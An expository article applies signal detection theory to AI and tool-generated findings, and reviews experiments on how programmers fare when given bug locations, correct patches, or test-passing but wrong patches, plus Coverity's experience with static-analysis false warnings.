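# AI findings that point to the right place but propose the wrong remedy: when they help human reviewers and when they mislead them

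## What a finding claims, and how signal detection theory scores it

AI systems now check a lot of work by people and other AI systems. A language model reads a change to a program and comments on the lines that look faulty. An image classifier outlines a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and hospital software stops a doctor's order to warn that two drugs interact. Each of these outputs is a finding, a single item that marks something as wrong and usually gives a location, an explanation and a proposed repair. A person, the overseer, then decides what to do with the finding and is responsible for the result. A finding can mark the right place and still propose the wrong repair. An overseer who accepts or rejects such a finding as a whole will either apply the wrong repair or discard the correct location.

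In an invented example, an online shop prints its orders fifty to a page. Line 42 of its program calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of orders by 50 and throwing away the remainder, so 120 orders give two pages and the last 20 are never printed. An AI reviewer comments on line 42 that the page count is one short because the program counts from zero, that the last order therefore goes missing, and that the fix is to add one to the result.

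The line is right. The explanation is half right, since the count is indeed one short for 120 orders, but the cause is the lost remainder, and as many as 49 orders can go missing. The repair is wrong, though it doesn't look it. With 120 orders, adding one gives three pages, and a test with 120 orders passes. With 100 orders the old count of two was already correct, and the shop now prints a blank third page. (The program should round up.)

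The comment contains three claims: a location (something is wrong at line 42), a diagnosis (what is wrong there and how serious it is), and a remedy (a particular change will fix it). Each can be true or false separately, except that if line 42 had been sound, any diagnosis of a fault there would have been false and there would have been nothing to remedy. The remedy can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a reviewer that wrongly blamed counting from zero might still have proposed rounding up.

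The claims also differ in how long they take to check. A programmer can see in a minute that line 42 mishandles remainders. It takes longer to show that a new line 42 is right for every number of orders and that nothing else in the program relied on the old count. If the remedy passes the test at hand, the programmer has little reason to start this longer check.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

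Signal detection theory is the usual way to score such claims. It applies wherever a person or a machine must answer yes or no based on noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with the example of someone who hears what may be footsteps on a foggy night and has to judge whether anyone is there. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory and wartime work on radar, and psychologists adopted it to study hearing and sight. The standard texts are Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory* (1991).

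An AI reviewer might be asked whether a file has a fault. If the file is faulty, flagging it is a hit and not flagging it is a miss. If the file is sound, flagging it is a false alarm and not flagging it is a correct rejection. Only two of the four rates are independent. The hit rate, H (called sensitivity in medicine), is the share of faulty files that the reviewer flags, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound files that it flags, so the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

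Signal detection theory explains these rates with a simple model. The detector reduces its evidence about an item to one number, which is higher on average for faulty items than for sound ones. The number varies within each group because the evidence is noisy. The standard version of the model assumes two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, with the curve for faulty items further to the right. The detector flags every item whose number exceeds a fixed threshold, called the criterion. H is the share of the area under the faulty curve that lies above the criterion, and F is the same share for the sound curve.

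Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a case with round numbers. The sound curve has its mean at 0 and the faulty curve at 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion sits at 0.5. Then 93.32% of the faulty items and 30.85% of the sound ones exceed it. Someone who sees only those two percentages can work back to the curves with the function z, which turns a share into a distance: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Here z(0.9332) is 1.5, so the criterion is 1.5 standard deviations below the faulty mean, and z(0.3085) is −0.5, so it is half a standard deviation above the sound mean. The two distances add up to the gap between the curves:

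d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2

This quantity, "d-prime", is the detector's discriminability. At zero the detector cannot tell faulty items from sound ones at all. The place of the criterion is a separate quantity,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is its distance from the midpoint where the curves cross. In the example c is −0.5, a lean towards flagging. A positive c belongs to a detector that holds back.

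For a sense of scale, *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) puts d′ at about 2.5 to 3.0 for radiologists who read mammograms at their own pace. In its experiment, 12 experienced readers saw single mammograms for a quarter of a second, and their d′ was 2.39 for masses in fatty breast tissue, where masses stand out, and 0.44 for masses in dense tissue, where they are harder to see.

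It is important to separate d′ from the criterion because a detector can raise its hit rate simply by flagging more, without getting better at telling signal from noise. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in a 1949 address, Garland told American radiologists that different readers classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that it came partly from differences in the readers' criteria. Radiologists were then given new instructions to review all the images with a lenient criterion, then review the positive ones again with a strict one.

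The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots H against F as the criterion moves from very strict to very lax. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and the criterion determines the point on it. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector, given one faulty item and one sound item, gives the faulty one the higher number. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Experimenters can trace the curve from confidence ratings by counting only the flags with the highest rating, then those with the two highest ratings, and so on. The same method works for an AI reviewer that attaches a score to each flag.

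d′ is independent of the criterion only if the curves are normal and equally wide. A single pair of rates is not enough to check this, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-width assumption as particularly suspect. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also make z infinite, a common problem when a test contains only a few planted errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. In Landy's example, 47 hits in 60 and 21 false alarms in 60 give a d′ of 1.17, or 1.15 after the correction.

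### Where the threshold should sit

The best criterion depends on how common real problems are and on what the two kinds of error cost. The derivation is short. Call the base rate, the share of items with a real problem before anyone looks, b. Once the evidence is in, the odds that this item is faulty are the base-rate odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the faulty curve at that point divided by the height of the sound curve. A flag is worth raising when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the detector should flag whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

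β = [(1 − b) / b] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The penalty for a false alarm is how much worse a needless flag is than silence about a sound item, and the penalty for a miss is how much worse silence is than a flag on a faulty one. The best value of the criterion c is ln β / d′.

Rare problems therefore call for a strict threshold, and problems that are very harmful to miss call for a lax one. These considerations conflict in Landy's example of an airport baggage screener. Almost no suitcase holds a bomb, which argues for requiring strong evidence before stopping a suitcase, but a missed bomb is a catastrophe and a needless search is an annoyance. The formula combines the two considerations, but someone must first decide how bad each kind of error is. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective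 value judgment".

People don't apply the formula well even when they know the numbers. According to Landy, observers in the typical experiment move their criterion in the right direction when base rates or payoffs become lopsided, but not far enough. This matters for oversight, where base rates are often very lopsided.

### Scoring the place

So far a hit has meant a correct yes about a whole item. A reviewer that flagged the shop's program because of line 7, which is fine, would therefore still score a hit, because the program has a fault elsewhere. This problem came up early in radiology. In *The FROC paradigm*, Chakraborty calls it "being right for the wrong reason" and shows how different scoring methods treat the same mammogram. The image has two real lesions. The radiologist noticed one, missed the other, and mistook two patches of normal tissue for lesions.

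Under ROC scoring, the radiologist gives one rating for the whole image, and a confident "diseased" rating on a diseased image counts as correct whatever prompted it. Under LROC scoring (the L is for "location"), the radiologist also marks the single most suspicious spot, and the hit counts only if the mark lands near a lesion. A guesser who calls every image diseased reaches a hit rate of 100% on an ROC curve, but on an LROC curve reaches only the probability of marking the right spot by chance. However, LROC scoring requires exactly one mark per image, even when the radiologist sees nothing to report.

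FROC ("free-response") scoring drops that demand. The reader makes as many marks as seem warranted, or none, and rates each one. This is the closest match to an AI code reviewer, which may leave one file alone and put six comments on the next. The vertical axis of an FROC curve is the share of all lesions that the reader marked correctly, so 30 correct marks on 40 lesions score 0.75. The horizontal axis is the number of wrong marks per image, which has no upper limit. For example, 35 wrong marks on 21 images score 1.67. This is not an ordinary false-alarm rate, because nobody can count the places where a reader might have made a wrong mark and didn't. For the same reason, the simple formula for d′ doesn't work for free marks.

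To explain why wrong marks have to count, Chakraborty uses the example of searching for the sun on a planet where thick cloud hides it and it could be anywhere in the sky. An observer who earns a dollar for marking the right spot and loses nothing for wrong marks will cover the whole sky with marks and find the sun every time. Similarly, an AI reviewer that comments on every line finds every bug. The FROC curve has lost support as a summary of performance, even from Chakraborty, whose later chapter is titled *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*. One difficulty is that two readers' curves end at different points along the horizontal axis, so the areas under them aren't directly comparable. The two underlying counts, real faults found and wrong marks per item, are still useful on their own.

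Both LROC and FROC need a rule for how close a mark must be to its target to count as correct, and the choice of rule affects the score. In the first radiological study with free marks, in the late 1970s, Bunch and colleagues drilled small holes in Teflon sheets, X-rayed them, and accepted a mark within about a millimetre of a hole. Chakraborty suggests accepting a mark within 10 mm of the centre of a round lesion 10 mm across. He also warns against any rigid definition.

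Takemura, Miyake and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, show how much a model's score can depend on the overlap required for a finding to count as correct. They ran one AI model on 164 chest scans from 121 hospitals and measured overlap as the volume shared by the AI's outline and the real tumour, divided by the total volume the two cover. With a required overlap of 0.1, the model found 95% of tumours and made 0.51 false marks per scan. With a required overlap of 0.5, the same model on the same scans found 87% and made 0.61. Both figures get worse because an outline that fails the stricter rule counts as both a missed tumour and a false mark. In *AI-Based Cancer Detection Model for Contrast-Enhanced Mammography*, the area under the first part of the FROC curve falls from 0.874 to 0.726 as the required overlap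 rises from 0.01 to 0.3.

A looser rule also makes lucky guesses more likely, which can't be seen from the headline score alone. Carrigan and colleagues asked readers to click on the mass after each brief glimpse. For dense breasts seen for a quarter of a second, 10.8% of the clicks after a correct detection fell on the mass itself. When the researchers accepted clicks within a 27 mm margin around the mass, the figure rose to 20.4%, but the score expected from random clicking also rose, from 4.4% to 9.1%. The readers did a little better than twice chance under either rule, so the near-doubling of their score is almost no evidence of how well they knew where the mass was.

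The right tolerance for location error depends on how the finding will be used. *Pixel-Level Segmentation of Retinal Breaks in Ultra-Widefield Fundus Images* accepts any overlap because many of the breaks are small and irregular. That suits a doctor who will look at the region anyway. In software, a programmer who will read the whole function loses little if a comment sits three lines from the fault, so scoring by function is fair. But a patch applied without review has to change the right lines, so the same finding can count as a hit if a person will review it and a miss if it will be applied automatically.

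### A thousand files

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 files, of which 20 (2%) are faulty. With a hit rate of 80%, it flags 16 of the faulty files and misses 4. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 sound files and passes the other 931. Of its 65 flags, 16 are correct, so its precision (the share of flags that mark a real problem) is about 25%.

This reviewer is a good detector, even though three in four of its flags are false. Its d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, at the lower end of the range for radiologists working at their own pace, and the area under its ROC curve is about 0.96. Most of its flags are false because the base rate is low. There are 49 sound files for every faulty one, so 5% of the sound files outnumber 80% of the faulty ones. A fairer comparison is with having no reviewer. A file picked at random is faulty 2% of the time, while a flagged file is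 faulty 25% of the time, about twelve times as often. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the reviewer is right about 947 files in 1,000, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 980.

Whether 49 false flags are too many depends on the costs. By the formula for β, this reviewer's threshold is the best one if a miss costs about 18 times as much as a false alarm. Other costs call for other thresholds on the same ROC curve, and precision swings widely between them:

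| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.25% | 7.5 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 18 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 94% | 17% | 18.7 | 166 | 10% |

A low precision is thus no proof of a poor detector. It may be the correct setting for a job where misses are expensive.

If 30% of the remedies on true flags are right, that is about 5 of the 16. The other 49 remedies are all wrong because they are for sound files, which need no repair. So about 5 of the 65 remedies are right, or 7%, compared with 25% of the locations.

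A reviewer who checks every flag opens 65 files and finds 16 faults, or about one for every four files. Without the flags, the reviewer would have to open 50 files to find one fault. Checking the flags is worthwhile as long as finding a fault is worth more than the effort of checking four files, which it nearly always is. A reviewer who applies every proposed remedy without reading it fixes 5 files, leaves 11 others changed but still faulty, and makes 49 needless changes to files that worked. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of one repair outweighs the harm of about 12 bad changes. Some of the needless changes will be harmless, but the 11 failed repairs are worse than they look because a recently patched file seems fixed.

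### The overseer as a second detector

The overseer also answers yes or no on noisy evidence, so they have their own d′ and criterion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs in these terms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory to design tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the AI's statements for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so a sound test also includes true but surprising statements and counts how often people wrongly change them.

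Labels such as "hit" need care because authors define the "signal" differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, counts a hit when the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit only when a person who initially disagreed with the AI accepts its correct advice. Someone who accepts everything therefore has a hit rate of zero under the first definition and 100% under the second.

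Two failures of overseers come up often in this field. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite better evidence against it, or failing to check what the machine didn't flag. In the example of the thousand files, it leads an overseer to apply the 60 wrong remedies and miss the 4 faulty files that weren't flagged. Alert fatigue is dismissing flags unread because most earlier ones were not worth reading.

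Alert fatigue reduces the number of false flags a person reads, as a stricter criterion would, but it loses more real faults for the same reduction. Suppose a tired overseer skips half of the 65 flags at random. The overseer then sees about 8 real faults and 24 or 25 false flags. If the team had instead raised the reviewer's threshold until it produced the same number of false flags, the reviewer would still have caught 14 of the 20 faults. The stricter threshold keeps more of the faults because it drops the weakest flags first instead of dropping flags at random.

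The base rate matters again when the overseer judges the remedies. Suppose the overseer accepts 90% of right remedies and 20% of wrong ones, a respectable d′ of 2.1. If the overseer judges all 65 remedies at once, they accept about 4 right ones and 12 wrong ones. If they first check the flagged places and reliably throw out the 49 false flags, they then accept about 4 right remedies and 2 wrong ones. The overseer is no better at judging remedies, but the share of right ones among the remedies they judge has risen from 7% to 30%. The old advice to radiologists to make a lenient pass and then a strict one works on the same principle, and it bears on when to show an overseer the remedy at all.

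## Programmers given a bug's location, with and without a proposed patch

Software engineers have directly tested whether a proposed remedy helps the person who has to judge it. They tell some programmers where a bug is, give others a patch that also shows the location, and count the correct repairs. The patches came from automatic program repair tools, which predate today's language models. Such a tool starts with a program that fails at least one test, meaning that its output for a fixed input differs from the expected output. The tool tries many small changes near the lines that look responsible and reports a change once every test passes.

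A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, as the online shop's page-count patch was, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. Researchers say such a patch "overfits" the tests.

### A method's name or a patch

For *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) recruited 95 people to repair five real bugs in Java programs: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualifying test. Everyone received the bug report and the tests, plus one aid for each bug, which was either the name of the method (a named block of code) that contained the bug, a low-quality patch, or a high-quality patch. The control group got the method name because a patch also reveals the bug's location, so even a patch with a useless fix might have seemed helpful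 when compared with no aid.

The quality labels came from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked patches by acceptability. The repair tools GenProg and PAR had produced two patches for each bug, and Tao and colleagues labeled the higher-ranked patch high-quality and the other low-quality. The labels are therefore relative, and they reflect how readable a patch is as well as whether it works. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs.

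For each bug, both the high-quality and the low-quality patch passed all the tests. For example, a loop in Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, reset the length of each entry in a list and crashed if an entry was missing. The high-quality patch checks that the entry exists before resetting it, while the low-quality patch deletes the body of the loop. Neither version crashes, and no test checked whether the entries were still reset.

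Participants submitted 337 repairs. A repair counted as correct only if it passed the tests and did what the original developers' fix did. Three evaluators separately judged whether repairs met the second condition.

| Aid | Correct repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Method name | 52 of 109 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 37 of 112 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |
| High-quality patch | 82 of 116 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |

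Compared with giving programmers only the method name, showing them a good patch raised the share of correct repairs by 23 percentage points and showing them a bad one lowered it by 15, so the value of showing patches depends on how often they are good. The gain is well established. In a regression that controls for the bug, the type of participant and years of Java experience, a high-quality patch multiplied the odds of a correct repair by 3.5. The loss is less certain, because a low-quality patch cut the odds by about 40% but the effect was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09). Still, students, engineers and crowd workers all did best with the good patch and worst with the bad one. The differences in time were not significant.

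The bad patches seem to have done harm even though the researchers warned participants that a patch might not fix the bug. The researchers also said they were holding back further tests and asked participants to justify each submission. Participants with a patch spent about as long on each bug as those without one, so most of them were probably not just pasting it in.

Results varied widely by bug. Fixing the hardest one required adding a condition five lines above the line that crashed. Of the repairs submitted by people given the high-quality patch, which added that condition, 70% were correct, compared with none from people given the low-quality patch or only the method name. On the easiest bug, which needed a routine check for a missing value, people given only the method name did better than people given either patch. On the Rhino loop, people given the low-quality patch did no worse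 than people given only the method name. Tao and colleagues suspect that the patch's deletion of the whole block looked too simple to trust, which would mean that bad patches mislead most when they look reasonable.

One weakness of the experiment is that participants could skip bugs. The students submitted 216 of a possible 220 repairs, but the engineers and crowd workers submitted only 121 of a possible 255. If the type of aid affected who gave up, the percentages are biased by an unknown amount.

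### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, separated correctness from readability. Their 40 participants, students with a median of six years' programming experience, each worked on four of nine real bugs, with about 30 minutes for each. In one of the four sessions, the participant had only the project's tests. In the other three, the participant also had one of three kinds of patch: the project developers' own fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a "deceptive" tool-generated patch that passed all the project's tests but didn't fully repair the bug. Participants didn't know where a patch came from or whether it was right, and the instructions warned them that passing the tests doesn't prove a bug is fixed. The researchers then checked the repairs by hand and with larger, independently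 generated sets of tests.

| Patch shown | Correct repair | Repair that only fits the tests | Repair that fails a test | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 169 instead of 160 because for one bug the tool's patch and the developers' fix were identical, and those nine sessions count in both rows.)

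Programmers repaired the bug correctly in 93.3% of attempts when given a correct patch, but when the patch was deceptive, 67.5% of attempts ended in a repair that passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug.

The paper reports that a correct patch from a tool raised debugging success by 14,000% and that a deceptive one cut it by 65%, but these figures are changes in odds, estimated by regression. The success rate was 38% with the tests alone, 98% with a correct patch from a tool and 20% with a deceptive one. The fall from 38% to 20% is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The rise in repairs that only fit the tests, from 15% to 67.5%, is far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

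Compared with sessions that had just the tests, the table shows 21 more repairs that only fit the tests in sessions with a deceptive patch. There were also 7 fewer correct repairs, 2 fewer repairs that failed a test, and 12 fewer sessions with no repair. This suggests that more than half of the extra bad repairs took the place of bugs that would have stayed visibly open.

Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that participants with more years of programming experience were better at recognising deceptive patches or repairing the bugs. All the participants were students, so this is weak evidence about senior engineers. But in Tao's experiment, people with above-average Java experience also did worse with a bad patch. 45% of their repairs were correct, compared with 60% when they were given the method name instead.

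Participants had some sense of which patches were bad. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated deceptive patches 6.05 on average and correct patches from a tool 8.75. One participant wrote that a deceptive patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how well they acted on this sense. If a correct repair after a correct patch counts as accepting the patch, and a repair that only fits the tests counts as accepting a deceptive one, participants accepted about 93% of the correct patches and 68% of the deceptive ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about −1.0, so they distinguished the two kinds poorly and leaned heavily towards accepting. The estimate is rough because some participants wrote their own repairs.

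Eladawy's control group had the tests but, unlike Tao's, was not told where the bug was. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the failing tests soon led people to the right method. Still, part of the benefit of a correct patch in this experiment must come from seeing which line to change. The experiment may also understate the harm of a deceptive patch. A control group that knew the faulty line would probably have made more than 15 correct repairs in 40, which would have widened the gap from the 8 in 40 made with a deceptive patch.

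### Five patches for a line that everyone knows

Cambronero and colleagues asked 12 doctoral students at MIT to repair two bugs in C programs, one in an image library and one in the PHP interpreter. Half of them got the exact faulty line. The other half got five patches from a repair tool called Prophet. All five patches changed that same line, so both groups had the same location. All five also passed all the tests, but only one was correct. The two groups submitted roughly the same number of correct repairs, in about the same time.

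The group given patches submitted 12 repairs, seven of which were supplied patches left unchanged. Few participants chose the correct patch. Screen recordings help explain why. Participants spent 21% of their time looking at the patches and another 7.5% searching the code for variables that the patches used. One of the wrong PHP patches added a condition on a variable called "ht", and a participant searched the whole file for it, though it plays no part in the correct repair. Participants also spent only about 3% of their time on patches that switched off a whole block of code, which looked drastic but was the right repair for the PHP bug.

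With six people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. Still, the outcome is what one would expect from Tao's result, because four of every five patches were wrong and a correct patch helps only someone who can pick it out.

### Wrong patches that helped

Liang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, gave people even more patches and found that wrong ones sometimes helped. In their first experiment, 30 students had 30 minutes for each of four bugs. They worked either without patches, with all the patches 13 repair tools had produced for the bug, or with those patches and a filter called InPaFer. The filter offers yes-or-no questions about the program, such as whether a method needs changing or whether a line should run during the failing test, and discards patches that conflict with the answers. In a second experiment,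 20 other people worked either with InPaFer or with a list of suspicious lines ranked by a tool that locates faults. The table gives successes out of ten (the InPaFer column is from the first experiment).

| Bug | Patches (of which correct) | No aid | Patches | Patches with InPaFer | Ranked lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 (4) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 (1) | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 (0) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
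| 4 | 24 (0) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Every patch for bugs 3 and 4 was wrong, but the patches raised the number of successes on bug 3 from 5 to 8 and lowered it on bug 4 from 10 to 5. The bug 3 patches contained part of the right code, and one participant said they had shown which library method to use. Liang and colleagues describe the bug 4 patches as meaningless code that may have misled people. In an earlier draft, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020) add that a few participants thought these patches did show where the fault was. This suggests that a correct location doesn't always make up for a nonsensical remedy. However, bug 4 also had three times as many patches as bug 3, and they also suggest in that draft that the number of wrong patches matters. With ten people in each group and one bug of each kind, the data can't separate the two explanations.

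For bug 2, the wrong patches were also in the wrong places. The fault was a loop that ran over too much of a list. Two of the wrong patches changed a condition in a different method, so the failing test took a shortcut that set the result to zero, and it passed. People did slightly worse with 48 patches to sort through, only one of them correct, than with no patches.

In the second experiment, people with InPaFer succeeded 37 times in 40, and people with ranked lines succeeded 27 times. Liang and colleagues conclude that patches help more than locations do. That seems too strong, because seven of the ten extra successes came from bug 1, where the ranked list put the faulty line 13th and the patches included correct ones. More than half of the participants said they would not read on if the top three lines were wrong. On bugs 3 and 4, where the faulty line came first or second, people with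 ranked lines succeeded 17 times in 20, and people with InPaFer 19 times. On bug 3, people given only a good location did at least as well as people given the eight partly correct patches without the filter, though the comparison is loose because the second experiment included professional developers.

Given the same patches, people succeeded in 39 of 40 sessions with the InPaFer filter and in 28 without it. Part of the improvement came from having fewer patches to read. But in 16 of the 40 sessions with the filter, participants also said that using it helped them understand the bug. InPaFer's questions make people think about what the program should do before they choose a patch.

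### What a location is worth on its own

Tools that only locate faults have existed longer than tools that repair them. A common kind compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. It then ranks all lines by suspicion, placing those that run mostly in failing tests near the top. For years, researchers scored such tools by how high they ranked the faulty line.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested whether programmers benefit from a ranked list of suspect lines. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students each worked on two bugs and had the list for one of them. The easier bug was in a game of Tetris, where the square block rose when the player rotated it. The harder one was in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. The list made little difference to most students. The average time on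 Tetris was 12:42 with the list and 14:14 without it, and on NanoXML 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was significant. The list clearly helped only the ten strongest students, those who solved both bugs, and only on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28). In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd place to 16th did not help.

Logs of the students' clicks partly explain why. Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but only one stopped using the tool then. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. It seems they didn't recognise the bug. Parnin and Orso argue that earlier research had wrongly assumed "perfect bug understanding", meaning that programmers know what is wrong with a faulty line as soon as they see it.

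The list may have helped in a way that the times don't show. The Tetris bug was a wrong setting for the number of positions the square block can take. Quite a few students without the list left that setting alone and removed the symptom by changing the rotation code. Nobody who used the list to fix the bug did this. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a location can draw people towards the cause, whereas a deceptive patch draws them towards repairing the symptom.

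Two replies from 2016 reached opposite conclusions. Xie and colleagues concluded in *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* that ranked lists could weaken programmers' ability to detect faults. Xia, Bao and colleagues objected in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* that the participants in that study were third-year students and that the researchers had planted the bugs in toy programs of 17 to 500 lines, the shortest of which a programmer could simply read.

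Xia and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment, with 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs from four sizeable open-source projects. They gave the developers the tests but no description of the bug. Some developers also got an "accurate" ranked list of lines, with the faulty line in the top five, and others got a "mediocre" one, with the faulty line between sixth and tenth.

| Aid | Bugs repaired | Average time per successful repair |
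|---|---|---|
| Accurate list | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Mediocre list | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

One bug was in a statistics routine that halved a whole number using division that discards the remainder, so it gave wrong results for odd numbers. None of the three developers without a list fixed it. One suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations was responsible. All three with the accurate list fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes.

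The researchers made these lists by hand rather than with a real tool, shuffling the lines that ran during the tests and putting the faulty line where they wanted it. The experiment therefore measures how much a good location helps, not how often tools supply one. The position of the faulty line largely explains why the results differ from Parnin and Orso's. Of the 24 developers given a list in Xia's experiment, 18 went through the first five lines in order and only 8 went on to the sixth. Readers like these would get little help from a list with the faulty line in 83rd or 16th place, as in some of Parnin and Orso's lists. In Parnin and Orso's Tetris task, the faulty line was seventh, about as good as in Xia's mediocre list, and the stronger students benefited.

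The evidence is still thin for such a large field. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 104 papers that cite Parnin and Orso and found that user studies remained mostly unexplored. Eladawy and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which fewer than 7% of program repair papers included an evaluation with users.

### Rebuilding the cause

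To repair a bug, a programmer has to find the faulty code, understand why it is faulty, and change it. A programmer given the location still has to work out the cause, usually by running the program and watching what happens there. Nearly all of Xia's developers with a list worked this way. They set breakpoints (places where the program pauses) on the first few lines in the list, ran the failing test, and looked at the values of the variables at each pause. A location therefore helps people who can work out the cause of the particular bug. Xia's professionals mostly could, and so could Parnin and Orso's strongest students on the easier bug. In Tao's experiment, nobody given only a method name managed to do so for the missing condition.

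A patch can reveal part of a bug's cause. The good patch for Tao's hardest bug showed which condition was missing, and the wrong patches for Liang's bug 3 at least named the right library method. But a wrong patch can also suggest a wrong cause, and if it passes the tests, it removes the most obvious sign that the bug remains. A programmer given only a location sees the test fail until they make a change that affects it, whereas one given a wrong patch that passes can stop immediately without understanding the bug.

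Eladawy's data fit this account. In written explanations after each session, participants failed to show that they understood the bug in 30% of the sessions with a correct patch and 75% of those with a deceptive one. Among those who hadn't understood, about three quarters submitted the patch they had been shown, whether it was right or wrong, so their outcome depended almost entirely on the tool. There is no matching figure for sessions without a patch, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from correct patches helping people understand the bug and how much from deceptive ones misleading them.

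The aids in these experiments gave programmers changed code or a ranked list of lines, but no explanation of the bug. A language model that reviews code usually offers one as well. Many of Parnin and Orso's participants asked for something similar, because they wanted to know why a line was on the list. A correct explanation could save the reader much of the work of understanding the bug, but a wrong one could make a bad patch more convincing. Language models may also produce a very different mix of good and bad patches from GenProg or Prophet. The percentages in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well programmers do with an AI reviewer. Bad patches that pass the tests are more likely to remain a problem, because they result from gaps in the tests, whatever tool wrote the patch.

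## Static-analysis warnings at Coverity, Google and Facebook

The programmers in those experiments had set aside time to fix a bug they knew was real. At work, warnings about code arrive while people are busy with something else, and some are false. Coverity, Google and Facebook have published detailed accounts of how programmers responded to warnings from static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it.

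A static analyser checks code against rules. One such rule is that a function must release any lock it takes, because a lock keeps other parts of the program away from shared data. The analyser traces the possible paths through the function and warns about any path on which the lock stays taken, so it can find faults that no test has triggered. However, some paths can never run, for example because they would need the same number to be above 10 and below 5, and warnings about them are false. No analyser can recognise every impossible path in every program, so its designers must choose between reporting the doubtful ones, which gives more false warnings, and skipping them, which misses more bugs. In signal detection terms, this is the choice of criterion. Deeper analysis can settle more of the doubtful cases, but it takes longer, and Coverity found that its results are harder to explain.

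### True warnings that users called false

In 2002, Coverity began selling a static analyser that had started as an academic research tool. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) report that, in their experience, when more than 30% of a tool's warnings are false, users ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Users who distrust the tool then label complicated but real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false warnings below 20% for its established checks, and it typically chose fewer false warnings over finding more bugs.

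This standard is much stricter than it may sound. In the example of the thousand files, 75% of the AI reviewer's flags were wrong. To reduce that to 20%, its owners would have to raise the threshold until it caught only 6 or 7 of the 20 faulty files instead of 16. Coverity also found that the first few warnings matter most, and that users tend to dismiss a tool if about the first three are false. If 20% of warnings are false, about one user in 125 will see three false ones at the start, compared with more than 40% of users if 75% are false.

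Bessey and colleagues first thought that better technology could eliminate false warnings. They changed their minds because users also rejected true warnings that they didn't understand. In one sales meeting, the tool had found code that kept using memory after giving it back to the system. The programmer replied that this was fine because nothing else asked for memory in between. Another programmer wrongly insisted that the C language standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array, and after a heated argument proposed that they agree to disagree. In both cases the tool had marked a real fault, but this didn't help because the programmer didn't accept the explanation.

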